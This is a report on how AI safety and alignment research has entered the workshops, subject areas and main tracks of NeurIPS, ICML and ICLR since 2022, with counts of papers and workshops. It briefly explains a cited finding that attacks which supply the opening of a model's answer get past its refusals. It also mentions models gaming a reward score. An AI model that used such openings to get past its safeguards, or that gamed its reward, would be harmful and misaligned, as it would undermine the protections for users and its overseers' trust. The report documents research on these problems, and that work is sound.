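# Safety and alignment at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2022: workshops, subject areas and main-track papers

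## How the three conferences accept papers, and what they had on safety before 2022

Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences rather than in journals. The three largest general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year and takes papers from across the field. For example, the topics in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* include computer vision, robotics, neuroscience and optimization.

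Some of those papers concern AI safety, meaning research on preventing harm from AI systems through misbehavior, misuse or loss of control. AI safety includes alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Since 2022 researchers have run a growing number of workshops on these subjects at the three conferences. The workshops did not necessarily bring safety research into the main tracks, because a workshop and its host conference choose papers in very different ways.

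The main track consists of the peer-reviewed papers that the conference itself selects and publishes in its proceedings. A workshop is a one-day meeting within the conference. Outside organizers propose it, run it and choose its papers.

### Why a main-track paper counts

*Submission policies for ICLR 2027* gives the program chairs' reasons for reviewing papers. Review identifies which findings deserve wide attention, since nobody can read everything. It also pushes authors to make their work sounder and gives papers credibility with people who cannot judge the technical merit themselves. The chairs add that institutions use publication to decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, because the real worth of a result may take years to show and they cannot wait that long.

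Publishing at a conference also gives researchers a say in what it publishes next. According to ICML's 2026 *Peer Review FAQ*, a reviewer must have been a primary author on at least two peer-reviewed papers at ICML, NeurIPS or a related venue, and an area chair (a more senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers) must be at least at the level of a junior professor. A new subject therefore starts with few qualified reviewers and area chairs of its own. ICLR's chairs report that about a fifth of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author among the conference's reviewers. Among papers that reached full review, the conference accepted this group at about half the rate of papers by program committee members. The gap does not necessarily show prejudice, since the chairs also say that many papers in the group were plainly poor or machine-written.

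*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances, an acceptance rate of 27.4%. But authors withdrew about 5,000 papers during the process, and the conference accepted 39% of the 13,763 that received a decision.

### One paper through the main track

Suppose a group has studied how language models can be talked into answering dangerous requests, and wants to publish at NeurIPS 2026. The authors register an abstract by 4 May and upload the paper by 6 May: nine pages of main text, without their names. They do this on OpenReview, the website on which these conferences and most of their workshops receive, review and list papers. On the submission form they pick a primary area, the one topic under which they file the paper. (Its wording may differ from that of the subject areas, the topics listed in the call for papers.)

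The subject area chosen for a paper may affect who judges it. NeurIPS (2026) says in its *Main Track Handbook* that it will, as far as possible, give each area chair papers from a single subject area and group the senior area chairs above them in the same way. Our group could reasonably submit its study under language models or under the socio-technical aspects of AI, and the choice would change which chairs handle it and which papers it competes with. Outsiders also use subject areas to count papers by topic. For example, abinzzz (2026), who keeps a personal index of 33,919 main-conference papers from 2025 and 2026, sorts those from OpenReview conferences by primary area.

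Reviewers then bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organizers assign them, leaving out anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a co-author from the past three years. Each reviewer writes a critique, grades the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The area chair reads the paper and its reviews and writes an initial meta-review before the authors respond. In it, the chair warns the authors that rejection is likely, lists questions whose answers could change the outcome, or, for relatively few papers, tells them that only small clarifications remain.

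Authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters, but they may not revise the paper. They then discuss it with the reviewers and area chair, who afterwards continue the discussion without them. The area chair writes a second meta-review with a decision and discusses it with a senior area chair, who then discusses it with the program chairs, who head the process. Authors hear the result on 24 September, about twenty weeks after submitting.

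An area chair may overrule the reviewers even when they all agree, provided the justification is as thorough as a full review. NeurIPS also warns its area chairs that reviewers often treat unfashionable subjects unfairly and favor more mainstream work, though it gives no figures. Such bias would have been a worry for safety research in the years when few reviewers worked on it.

ICLR follows much the same procedure on a different schedule. For the 2026 meeting, its *Call for Papers* set the submission date at 24 September, the release of reviews at 11 November and the final decisions at 25 January. ICLR makes rejected papers public, with their authors' names, so an outsider can estimate how papers on a given topic fared against the rest. NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree, so their public record includes all accepted papers but only a self-selected sample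 of rejected ones.

### The same paper at a workshop

Our group could also send its study to a workshop. Formats vary, but AI-Native Academia, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on how scientific institutions should respond to AI-written papers and reviews, is fairly typical. It has a short track of up to four pages and a long track of up to nine, with submissions due through OpenReview by 29 August. NeurIPS requires every workshop to notify authors by 29 September, so the review takes a month at most.

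In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, the workshop chairs, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, ask organizers to recruit enough reviewers for each paper to get three reviews and for nobody to review more than three papers. Many journals get no more reviews than that, but workshop review is lighter because it is quick, the organizers decide how to turn reviews into decisions, and less depends on the result. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, so they stay out of the proceedings and do not count as publications. Organizers may list the accepted papers publicly on OpenReview or elsewhere, but they don't have to, so the public record of a workshop may be incomplete.

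Non-archival status also lets authors submit the same work to a workshop and then to the main track. NeurIPS accepts submissions already presented at a non-archival workshop, and tells reviewers who recognize such a paper not to say so, to keep its authors anonymous. ICML's 2026 *Call For Papers* likewise exempts work shown at workshops without published proceedings from its ban on submitting the same paper twice. Authors therefore lose nothing by showing a paper at a workshop first, and they may gain criticism, contacts and a deadline for finishing a draft. A group that presents at a NeurIPS workshop in December still has time to revise the paper before the ICML deadline, which in 2026 fell on 28 January.

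Many authors submit to a workshop before they receive a main-track decision. The organizers of the NeuroAI Workshop at NeurIPS 2024 invited short versions of papers that were also under submission to the main conference. Submitting to both is a sensible hedge against rejection, since the suggested workshop deadline for 2026 came nearly four weeks before the main-track decisions. But Zamzmi and colleagues, writing for NeurIPS, say that work presented at the main conference should not also appear in a workshop, and they expect organizers to discourage it.

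### How a workshop comes to exist

NeurIPS selects its workshops, including those on safety, from competing proposals by teams of researchers rather than commissioning them. For 2026, a proposal may have at most three pages on the topic and program and two on the organizers. The conference appoints a few researchers as workshop chairs for the year, and they recruit reviewers to assess the proposals against published criteria. The criteria of Zamzmi and colleagues include the importance and freshness of the topic, room for discussion, the diversity of the team and speakers, the organizers' experience, and why the workshop is needed now. The chairs then decide by consensus and say they do not add up scores. Neither chairs nor reviewers may judge a proposal with an organizer from their own institution.

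The number of rooms limits how many workshops a conference can accept. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the chairs accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals and tried to balance research areas. The 2022 chairs worked in the same way when they accepted the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* that reviews of proposals are perhaps more subjective than reviews of papers. An accepted workshop is therefore evidence that a few chairs thought its topic timely and its team competent. They make that decision before any papers are submitted to the workshop.

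The rules on similar proposals affect any count of safety workshops. Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, say that ICLR will choose only one proposal where several strong ones overlap; NeurIPS may take one or two. Both conferences say they have no preference about whether a workshop belongs to a series. ICML, in its *Call for Post-Conference Workshops* for 2026, prefers first or second editions to long-running ones. It gives "AI Safety" as an example of a title too broad to distinguish a proposal, and "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts" as a better one. The second title refers to how unsure a model should be when the data no longer resemble its training data. Many people would call that a safety topic, so a team that follows ICML's advice may well run a safety workshop that a search for the word "safety" misses.

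### Safety-themed workshops up to early 2022

Safety was occasionally on the program before the 2022 workshop, as the names of three earlier meetings suggest: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (2016), Aligned Artificial Intelligence (NIPS 2017) and Safe Machine Learning (ICLR 2019). The names don't show how many papers the meetings drew or what the papers were about.

The ICLR 2022 workshop Socially Responsible Machine Learning, held some months before the NeurIPS safety workshop, has a fuller record. *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, by its twelve organizers (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues), starts from three documented failings of learned models: they discriminate against already disadvantaged groups, they are vulnerable to attacks on their security and on the privacy of their training data, and they make predictions that are hard to justify. The organizers asked for work on fairness,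 transparency, interpretability, privacy and robustness, and on how these interact.

The papers fit the organizers' list of topics. One shows that six leading attacks on language models, which use deliberately altered text, lost their effect once the text had been translated into another language and back. Others present ways to remove demographic bias from trained classifiers, or to release statistics about households without exposing the people in them. Much of this work is AI ethics, research on harms to people and groups such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and much of the rest is computer security. The list of topics does not include systems that pursue the wrong goal or escape their operators' control.

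### The four-part agenda

Hendrycks (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, proposed a different way of dividing the ground. The paper defines ML safety as machine-learning research that aims to make the adoption of the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", long-tail risks being those that are rare but severe. It concentrates on problems that stand to get worse as systems grow more capable, and sorts them under four headings:

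- Robustness is withstanding hazards. A robust model keeps working when an adversary tampers with its input or when conditions turn unusual.
- Monitoring is identifying hazards, for instance by detecting anomalies or by inspecting a model's internal workings for behavior that nobody intended.
- Alignment is steering the system, which is difficult because human values are hard to write down as a target for training.
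- Systemic safety is reducing the hazards of deployment, meaning dangers in the way people and institutions handle a system, such as weak defenses against cyberattack.

Hendrycks describes some of these problems, robustness in particular, as long-standing. The scheme thus grouped alignment, which was new to these conferences, with a subject their reviewers already knew. The 2022 safety workshop used the four headings as its scope, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) names the same four as the key approaches to making AI systems safe and secure. Counting everything under these headings as safety would include many main-track papers from well before 2021, most of them by people who would have said they worked on robustness. Fairness, which was prominent at Socially Responsible Machine Learning, is not among the headings.

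### What "moving toward the main track" can mean

The phrase covers three developments, which need not go together.

A few program chairs can list safety among a conference's subject areas. This shows authors that safety papers are welcome, and it may change who judges them if the conference groups its area chairs by subject. But the conference could still accept no more safety papers than before.

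The main track may accept more safety papers. Whether it does depends on what counts as a safety paper and on whether one looks at the number of such papers or their share of the total. The conferences have grown so fast that the number of papers on almost any topic has gone up.

Another possibility is that papers that began at a safety workshop later pass main-track review. Of the three developments, only this one connects the workshops with the main track. A paper that appears at a workshop and in the same year's main track is not an example, because authors may submit to both at once and were aiming at the main track from the start. A paper that appears at a workshop one year and in the proceedings the next is better evidence that workshops lead to the main track, though it might have been accepted without the workshop.

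## What the calls for papers and submission forms list

Since its 2025 meeting, ICLR has worded the safety topic differently in its call for papers and in the primary areas on its submission form. Its chairs describe the list in the call as non-exhaustive, whereas authors must choose one of the areas on the form.

### ICLR's wording from 2022 to 2026

For each ICLR meeting, the table lists the topic in the call for papers that covers safety and the primary area on the submission form that covers it. A dash means the evidence is missing.

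| Meeting | Call for papers | Submission form |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2022 | societal considerations of representation learning including fairness, safety, privacy, and interpretability | – |
| ICLR 2023 | societal considerations of representation learning including fairness, safety, privacy, and interpretability, and explainability | – |
| ICLR 2024 | societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy | societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy |
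| ICLR 2025 | societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy | alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations |
| ICLR 2026 | societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy | alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations |

ICLR's 2022 call for papers already included "safety" as one of several societal considerations, along with fairness, privacy and interpretability. The conference met some months before that year's NeurIPS safety workshop, so the workshop could not have influenced the call. ICLR's 2023 call added explainability to the group.

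ICLR then revised its 2024 call before the submission deadline. In an earlier version, preserved in the IEEE Information Theory Society's announcement *The Twelfth International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR)*, the societal topic still ends with "and interpretability". The final version no longer includes interpretability in that topic. This may have been just tidying, since the chairs had rewritten the entire list, expanding it from 14 topics to 20 and giving generative models, causal reasoning, and datasets and benchmarks their own entries. They also kept a separate topic, "visualization or interpretation of learned representations", which appears in every ICLR call from 2022 to 2026. The revision therefore reduced the number of listed topics that fit an interpretability paper from two to one.

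ICLR added "alignment" to the name of its safety area a year later, but only on the submission form. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of how much reviewers had used ChatGPT, groups the ICLR 2024 papers by primary area, and the safety area there has the same wording as the call. In a dataset of ICLR 2025 submissions on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data, the area's name begins with "alignment". ICLR must therefore have added the word between September 2023 and September 2024, when the two submission sites opened. The 2025 and 2026 calls kept the old wording.

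In the 2024 form, fairness, safety and privacy were examples of societal considerations. Since 2025, the form has listed them as separate items alongside societal considerations, with alignment first. An author whose paper concerns, say, a flaw in how developers train chatbots no longer has to consider it a paper about society to file it under this subject area.

Safety papers could also fit under other areas on the 2025 form. One is "interpretability and explainable AI", where the Hugging Face dataset lists a highly rated paper on why language models make things up, which many people would consider a safety problem. Another is "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs" (large language models). *InnoEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating research ideas, includes this area in its list for ICLR 2025, but ICLR's calls for papers have no such topic.

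These wordings are weak evidence that safety workshops influenced the chairs. The word "alignment" was added about two years after the 2022 workshop, so the workshop could have had some influence. But by then language models had become a major subject, and training them to follow people's preferences was a standard step in building a chatbot. Even chairs who had never attended a safety workshop would have had good reason to add the word, and to offer an area for language models.

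### How many papers authors filed under the ICLR area

ICLR is the obvious place to count papers by area. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only top conference that makes public the complete review record of every submission.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* counts 535 papers under "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" at ICLR 2024, when the submission form did not yet mention alignment. That was about 7% of the 7,304 submissions listed in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview*. The area was medium-sized, with nearly twice as many papers as datasets and benchmarks (271) and about half as many as representation learning for vision, audio, language and other modalities (1,037). Papers on fairness and privacy had the same label, so the count does not measure how many papers were about safety.

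ICLR accepted 2,260 papers in 2024, or 31% of submissions. The count of 535 does not include decisions, so it doesn't show whether papers in the societal area had a higher or lower acceptance rate. Calculating the area's rate would require each paper's label and decision, which are both public. The Hugging Face dataset for 2025, for example, includes both for about 11,500 papers.

Such a calculation would have to treat withdrawn papers consistently. At ICLR 2024, authors withdrew 1,655 papers, and the conference accepted 31% of all submissions but about 40% of those it decided on. If authors in one area withdrew more readily than others after poor reviews, the acceptance rate among that area's remaining papers would be inflated.

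Acceptance rates could also differ for reasons other than reviewers' attitude to the subject. Zhao and colleagues studied over 18,000 reviewed submissions to ICLR 2026 and found that ratings rose with the reputation of the authors' institutions, even for papers with no public preprint, whose authors reviewers would have had trouble identifying. They acknowledge that well-known institutions may produce better papers. Either way, an area with many authors from leading universities and AI companies would probably have a high acceptance rate.

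*Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, is first in the Hugging Face list for ICLR 2025, with an average score of 9.5 out of 10 and alignment as its area. It was also one of three outstanding papers, from 11,603 submissions (ICLR, 2025). The researchers argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a language model's answers. This would explain why several known attacks work, including ones that supply the opening of the answer, so that the model starts past the point where it would have refused. Qi and colleagues also showed that extending the effect of the training beyond the first tokens made models more robust to some common attacks. The paper's success is little evidence of how the average paper in the area fared.

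The conference's growth would complicate any comparison over time. Submissions rose from about 7,300 for 2024 to 11,603 for 2025 and 19,525 for 2026. If the area had kept its 7% share, it would have grown from 535 papers to about 850 and then about 1,400, with no change in researchers' interest relative to other topics. The change of wording would also complicate the comparison, because authors were choosing a slightly different area from 2025 onwards.

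### One label for several subjects

The 2026 submissions show how varied the area is. Among the papers filed under it in a second dataset on Hugging Face are these:

- A method for federated learning, which trains a model on data held on many separate devices without collecting that data in one place. The authors designed it for devices with little computing power, and its connection with the area is privacy.
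- A way of altering images imperceptibly so that AI image editors fail to manipulate them, as a defense against deepfakes and the unauthorized use of copyrighted pictures. The authors chose "AI Safety" as one of their keywords.
- A technique for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer. It aims to make training more stable and to stop the model from finding ways to score well without giving good answers.

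All three fit the label, but only the last is about alignment, and none concerns a loss of control over AI systems. Someone who knows enough to review one might struggle to review the other two.

Federated learning could account for more than a fifth of the 535 papers in the societal area. Paper Copilot counts 121 ICLR 2024 papers with the keyword "Federated Learning", though they may be spread over several areas.

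The label also misses relevant papers. A benchmark for training neural networks under fairness constraints is listed under datasets and benchmarks, although the title of the alignment area includes fairness. The paper fit both areas, but a paper can have only one primary area. Researchers who build tests for dangerous behavior in language models face the same choice.

The area label matters most to authors when a conference groups its area chairs by subject, as NeurIPS tries to do. If ICLR had done so in 2024, when each area chair handled about 12 papers, the societal area would have needed around 46 area chairs. That is enough to include specialists in fairness, privacy and safety. But the label would not have shown which specialist a paper needed, so the organizers would have had to rely on its keywords, its abstract or reviewers' bids.

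Renaming an area can also change its size without any change in the research. A paper on learning from human feedback could have gone under reinforcement learning in 2024, but a year later another option began with the word "alignment". If that area grew between the two meetings, some of the growth probably came from papers that would otherwise have gone under other areas. Chairs may also have added the word because they were already receiving many alignment papers that did not clearly fit any area. Some researchers therefore prefer to count safety papers by title and abstract, as *Whose Safety?* (2026) does, rather than by the area authors chose.

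### NeurIPS and ICML

*InnoEval* also lists the NeurIPS 2025 areas, where safety appears under a broader label, "Social and economic aspects of machine learning". The examples for this area are fairness, privacy, safety, interpretability, human-AI interaction, and strategic behavior (how people or programs act when each tries to anticipate the others). ICLR listed some of these subjects elsewhere, and interpretability had its own area there. Comparing the two areas would therefore show more about how the chairs divided up the field than about how much safety research each conference attracted.

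In 2025, NeurIPS grouped foundation models and LLMs with network architectures and generative models under the broad heading of deep learning, so a paper on aligning a language model could plausibly fit at least two subject areas. The same choice exists in the 2026 call, whose topics include language models and the socio-technical aspects of AI.

ICML asks authors to choose a broad field and then a subject within it. In a Hugging Face dataset of ICML 2026 papers, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, a paper on training language models to satisfy conflicting human preferences, has "AI Safety" and "LLM Preference Alignment" among its keywords, but its primary area is large language models, within deep learning. Someone who counted safety papers only under the social areas would miss it, although ICML selected it as a spotlight, a distinction for a minority of accepted papers.

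A nested form can distinguish safety from fairness or privacy more finely than ICLR's single label, if authors use the distinctions. For the alignment paper, the authors chose the subject area for the kind of model they studied, though they could have chosen one for the problem they wanted to solve. Many papers on the safety of language models could be classified the same way. One paper isn't enough to tell how often this happens, or in which year ICML first let authors choose safety or alignment separately.

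### Position papers

Main-track papers usually report a result, such as a theorem, a new method or a measurement. Some safety work consists mainly of argument, for instance that a certain kind of failure deserves more attention or that developers should adopt a certain rule. Since 2024, ICML has had a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. NeurIPS has had one since 2025, and neither track is reserved for safety.

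The position-paper tracks are small. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), an experiment and survey conducted at ICML 2026, reports 743 submissions to the position track and 23,918 to the main track. Position papers were 3% of the total, so even if a large proportion of them concerned safety, they would have added little to the number of safety papers at the conference.

Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, examined what sort of argument the tracks attract. They collected every publicly accessible 2025 submission with at least one complete review, 95 from NeurIPS and 96 from ICML. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to classify each paper by its main claim three times, and kept the majority label. A human annotator who had not seen the model's labels agreed with 81% of them.

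Three quarters of the papers (143 of 191) were reformist, meaning they proposed a change to an existing practice, such as replacing a benchmark that has become too easy. Only 33 were normative, meaning they urged the field to take up a new direction. Yang and colleagues' example of a normative claim is that safety should be a mainstream research agenda in machine learning. The audit did not sort papers by subject, so it does not show how many were about safety. Some safety papers may well be among the reformist ones, because a paper that criticizes how companies test their models for dangerous behavior would belong there.

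Papers that relied on argument alone were rarer still. Yang and colleagues found 24 that neither presented or proposed a measurement, experiment or dataset nor criticized an existing benchmark. Reviewers gave these an average rating of 6.5 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for papers that included a measurement study and 6.0 for critiques of benchmarks. (Yang and colleagues doubled ICML's ratings, which use a five-point scale, to match those of NeurIPS.) They found no systematic relationship between the kind of evidence in a paper and its rating. Normative and reformist papers also received nearly identical ratings, 6.29 and 6.24.

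This is mildly encouraging for people who want to publish a safety argument without an experiment, but the sample is seriously flawed because rejected position papers disappear from public view when their authors withdraw them. Yang and colleagues warn that the missing papers may differ in kind from those that remain. The sample contains 40 accepted papers out of 95 from NeurIPS and 73 out of 96 from ICML, but these figures can't be used as acceptance rates because both conferences rejected more papers than the sample includes.

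Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons why normative papers are scarce. Reviewers can check the evidence that a benchmark is faulty, but a claim that researchers should prioritize a new problem depends on a judgment about where the field is going. Authors may therefore expect reviewers to prefer the first sort of paper. Junior researchers also have reason to worry that hiring committees will see a paper proposing a new direction as speculation. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them, and the similar ratings are not evidence that reviewers penalize submitted normative papers.

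Yang and colleagues compare the 2025 submissions with a handful of papers that changed the direction of machine learning. Of these, they consider *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the closest to a pure position paper. Amodei and colleagues published it in 2016, eight years before ICML opened its position track. It divided AI safety into five categories of problem and proposed experiments for each, and Yang and colleagues think these structured much of the later research on alignment.

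Yang and colleagues say such papers are influential partly because they give other researchers something to build on or test. Only one of the 191 papers in the 2025 sample explicitly stated what observation would undermine its position. That omission seems an especially serious weakness in arguments about the dangers of future AI systems, because readers cannot check the prediction against an existing system.

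### Contribution types at NeurIPS 2026

For 2026, NeurIPS classifies papers by type of contribution as well as by subject. According to FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026*, a preview in the French technology press, the types are general research, theory, research aimed at practical use, exploratory concepts with high potential, negative results, datasets, and position papers.

Some of these categories could suit safety work that is hard to judge by improvements in performance. If a promising defense against attacks on language models failed, researchers could present that finding as a negative result. They could present an idea for supervising AI systems more capable than today's as an exploratory concept, since it couldn't be fully tested until those systems exist. FrenchWeb interprets the categories as a sign that NeurIPS now values careful evaluation and challenges to prevailing assumptions as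 well as performance.

The categories do not single out safety, however. FrenchWeb says the examples NeurIPS has highlighted include *Segment Anything*, a paper on a general-purpose model for picking out objects in images, and research on the fundamental limits of algorithmic fairness. FrenchWeb mentions no example from alignment research.

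## Safety-themed workshops counted year by year

The calls for papers show which subjects the chairs wanted. Every workshop starts as a proposal from outside researchers, so workshop programs also reflect what they wanted to organize. Counting the safety workshops requires a rule for which ones qualify.

### The counting rule

The narrow count includes workshops whose title or stated aim names safety or alignment. The broad count also includes workshops that name trustworthiness, robustness, interpretability, fairness, privacy or regulation.

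"Explainable" counts as interpretability, "responsible" as trustworthiness and "governance" as regulation. Robustness covers attacks on models, so the broad count includes titles with "adversarial", "backdoors" (hidden triggers that make a trained model misbehave), "red teaming" (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures) or "security". More loosely related words, such as "reliable" and "verified", do not count.

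The words must also refer to AI systems, their developers or their data. Neither count therefore includes ICLR's 2025 workshop on Representational Alignment, which compared how natural and artificial intelligences represent the world, or NeurIPS 2026's Responsible Communication of Machine Learning Research in Biomedicine, whose title is about how scientists report their work.

NeurIPS and ICML announce their accepted workshops only by title, so the table applies the rule to titles alone to keep the years comparable. The NeurIPS rows use the announcement by Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* by Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* by Salim, Han and colleagues (2024), the conference's online schedule for 2025, and its announcement for 2026. The ICML row uses *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*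 by Neu and Paquette (2026), and the ICLR row uses that conference's online program.

| Meeting | Workshops | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 62 | 1 (2%) | 6 (10%) |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 58 | 0 | 7 (12%) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 3 (5%) | 12 (21%) |
| NeurIPS 2025 (7 December only) | 26 | 0 | 3 (12%) |
| NeurIPS 2026 (as announced) | 102 | 4 (4%) | 18 (18%) |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 4 (10%) |
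| ICML 2026 | 43 | 3 (7%) | 9 (21%) |

The NeurIPS 2022 row leaves out a workshop on adversarialism and the law, which the announcement marks as cancelled. ICML accepted 44 workshops for 2026, but its announcement lists 43.

Only NeurIPS has enough complete programs in the table to show a trend. Its broad share doubled between 2022 and 2024. Most of the rise came in 2024, when the count went from seven to twelve even though the program shrank by two workshops. The count rose again for 2026, but the program had nearly doubled, so the share fell slightly.

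The narrow count is too small to show much. One workshop was nearly 2% of the NeurIPS 2024 program, so a single team's choice of title could change the share by a third. The narrow count is zero for 2023, but that year's program still included two workshops from the broad count, Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) and Multi-Agent Security.

The 2025 row can't be compared with the others because it covers only one of two workshop days in San Diego, and NeurIPS (2025) also held workshops in Mexico City on 30 November and 1 December. Workshop titles can also mislead. Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning, on the San Diego schedule, sounds like pure mathematics, but NeurIPS describes its subject as a way of enforcing requirements such as fairness and safety during training.

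### ICLR 2025 counted both ways

ICLR published descriptions of 39 of its 40 workshops for 2025, so the full rule can be applied to that meeting.

Judging by titles, the narrow count includes only Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment. The broad count adds Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications, a workshop on explainable AI for science (XAI4Science), and one on AI in finance whose title ends with "Responsible AI". That makes four workshops, or 10% of the program.

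Also counting workshops whose descriptions name one of the subjects among their topics or goals raises the narrow count from one to three and the broad count from four to twelve, or 30% of the program. Mentions that appear only as background, such as a sentence on why the topic is urgent, still don't count.

These are the eight additions, along with two workshops whose classification stays the same but is open to argument:

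| Workshop | Relevant part of the description | Titles only | Titles and aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Models in the Wild | safety, fairness and privacy, within one of four groups of questions | neither | narrow |
| I Can't Believe It's Not Better | safety concerns, among possible failures of deployed models | neither | narrow |
| Spurious Correlation and Shortcut Learning | building robust models | neither | broad |
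| GenAI Watermarking | attacks on watermarks; interpretability | neither | broad |
| Synthetic data | privacy-preserving methods | neither | broad |
| Sparsity in LLMs | advances in interpretability, among other benefits | neither | broad |
| Agentic AI for Science | trustworthiness, among several challenges | neither | broad |
| Reasoning and Planning for LLMs | explainability, among "broader themes" | neither | broad |
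| Building Trust in LLMs | safety, but only as a concern that motivates the workshop | broad | broad |
| Uncertainty and Hallucination | when to trust a model, but only as background | neither | neither |

Some of these results are odd. Foundation Models in the Wild, a general workshop on putting large models to use, is in the narrow count because of one word in a list. Building Trust in LLMs was left out, although it covered guardrails (checks that stop a model from producing forbidden output), explainability and regulation. Most safety researchers would surely have found the trust workshop more relevant.

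Watermarking hides a signal in text, images or audio, for example to show that an AI system produced them. The organizers of the watermarking workshop complained that the subject gets lost in wider discussions of robustness, security and safety, and argued that it needed its own space. The rule still counts their workshop as safety-themed.

A stricter count, limited to workshops devoted mainly to one of the listed subjects, would probably include six: bidirectional alignment, trust in LLMs, explainable AI for science, spurious correlation (where a model relies on a misleading pattern in its training data), watermarking, and uncertainty and hallucination. These make up 15% of the program.

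So the broad share of one meeting could be 10%, 15% or 30%, a range wider than the increase in the NeurIPS title count between 2022 and 2024. That increase is still informative because the same rule produced both figures, but the percentage of workshops that are about safety means little without the counting rule.

### Competition for places

The number of proposals has grown much faster than the number of rooms. The rates below are shares of all submitted proposals, except that ICML's rates exclude a handful that organizers withdrew or ICML rejected without full consideration.

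| Meeting | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 | 102 | 21% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 151 | 40 | 26% |
| ICML 2025 | about 150 | – | – |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |

Some of these proposals broke the rules. ICLR considered 135 of its 151 proposals for 2026 valid, and counting only those would raise the rate to 30%. NeurIPS considered 454 of its 477 valid.

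NeurIPS accepted the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety in 2022, when it was accepting more than half of all workshop proposals. Acceptance that year was therefore weaker evidence of the chairs' interest than it would be now. The acceptance rate has since fallen, which makes the program depend more on how the chairs choose, and this differs among the three conferences.

Each NeurIPS workshop proposal received at least three reviews in 2023. For 2024 and 2026 the conference promised only two, although it had recruited more reviewers. Each ICLR proposal for 2026 received at least three reviews, and the chairs then tried to avoid repeating topics, speakers and organizers across workshops.

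ICML's two workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, selected the 2026 workshops themselves. One chair read each proposal and removed it if it had any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or a vague schedule. About 70 remained, and the chairs thought all of them would have made great workshops. They then grouped proposals on similar topics, compared them and discussed them over several video calls. They acknowledge that some decisions reflected their personal taste as scientists.

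This balancing limits how many workshops a popular subject gets. At least 60 of ICML's 247 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in their titles, and the chairs accepted only a handful to leave space for other topics. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often using other software.) Salim and colleagues likewise turned away strong proposals on large language models for NeurIPS 2024. If safety became popular enough, its share of the program could level off while its share of proposals kept rising. The announcements don't include the titles of rejected proposals, so outsiders can't check whether this has happened.

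The counts also don't reflect a workshop's size. The organizers of ICLR's 2025 workshop on world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change) expected more than 250 submissions and 1,500 participants, but it still counts as one workshop. NeurIPS requires organizers who have held a workshop before to report how many papers it received and accepted, but the announcements don't include these figures for individual workshops, nor do they give attendance or any information about the quality of the papers. The format also differed in 2022, when both Machine Learning Safety and Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning met online, a week after the in-person workshops.

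### How the themes changed

The counted workshops of 2022 were mostly about trustworthy machine learning in general:

- Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning had the widest title of the group.
- Robustness in Sequence Modeling was about models for ordered data, such as text.
- Progress and Challenges in Building Trustworthy Embodied AI dealt with systems that act through a body, such as robots.

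Workshops on language models and other generative systems came next. SoLaR first appeared at NeurIPS in 2023 and returned in 2024, when Red Teaming GenAI and Safe Generative AI joined it. Building Trust in LLMs followed at ICLR in 2025. The timing fits the spread of chatbots after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Some of the safety workshops were about agents. Multi-Agent Security, at NeurIPS 2023, covered the risks and opportunities of interaction between agents. Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents followed at NeurIPS 2024. The second edition of Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond was on ICML's 2026 program. ICML turned down many agent proposals, and this was one of the few it accepted. NeurIPS has accepted the third edition for December.

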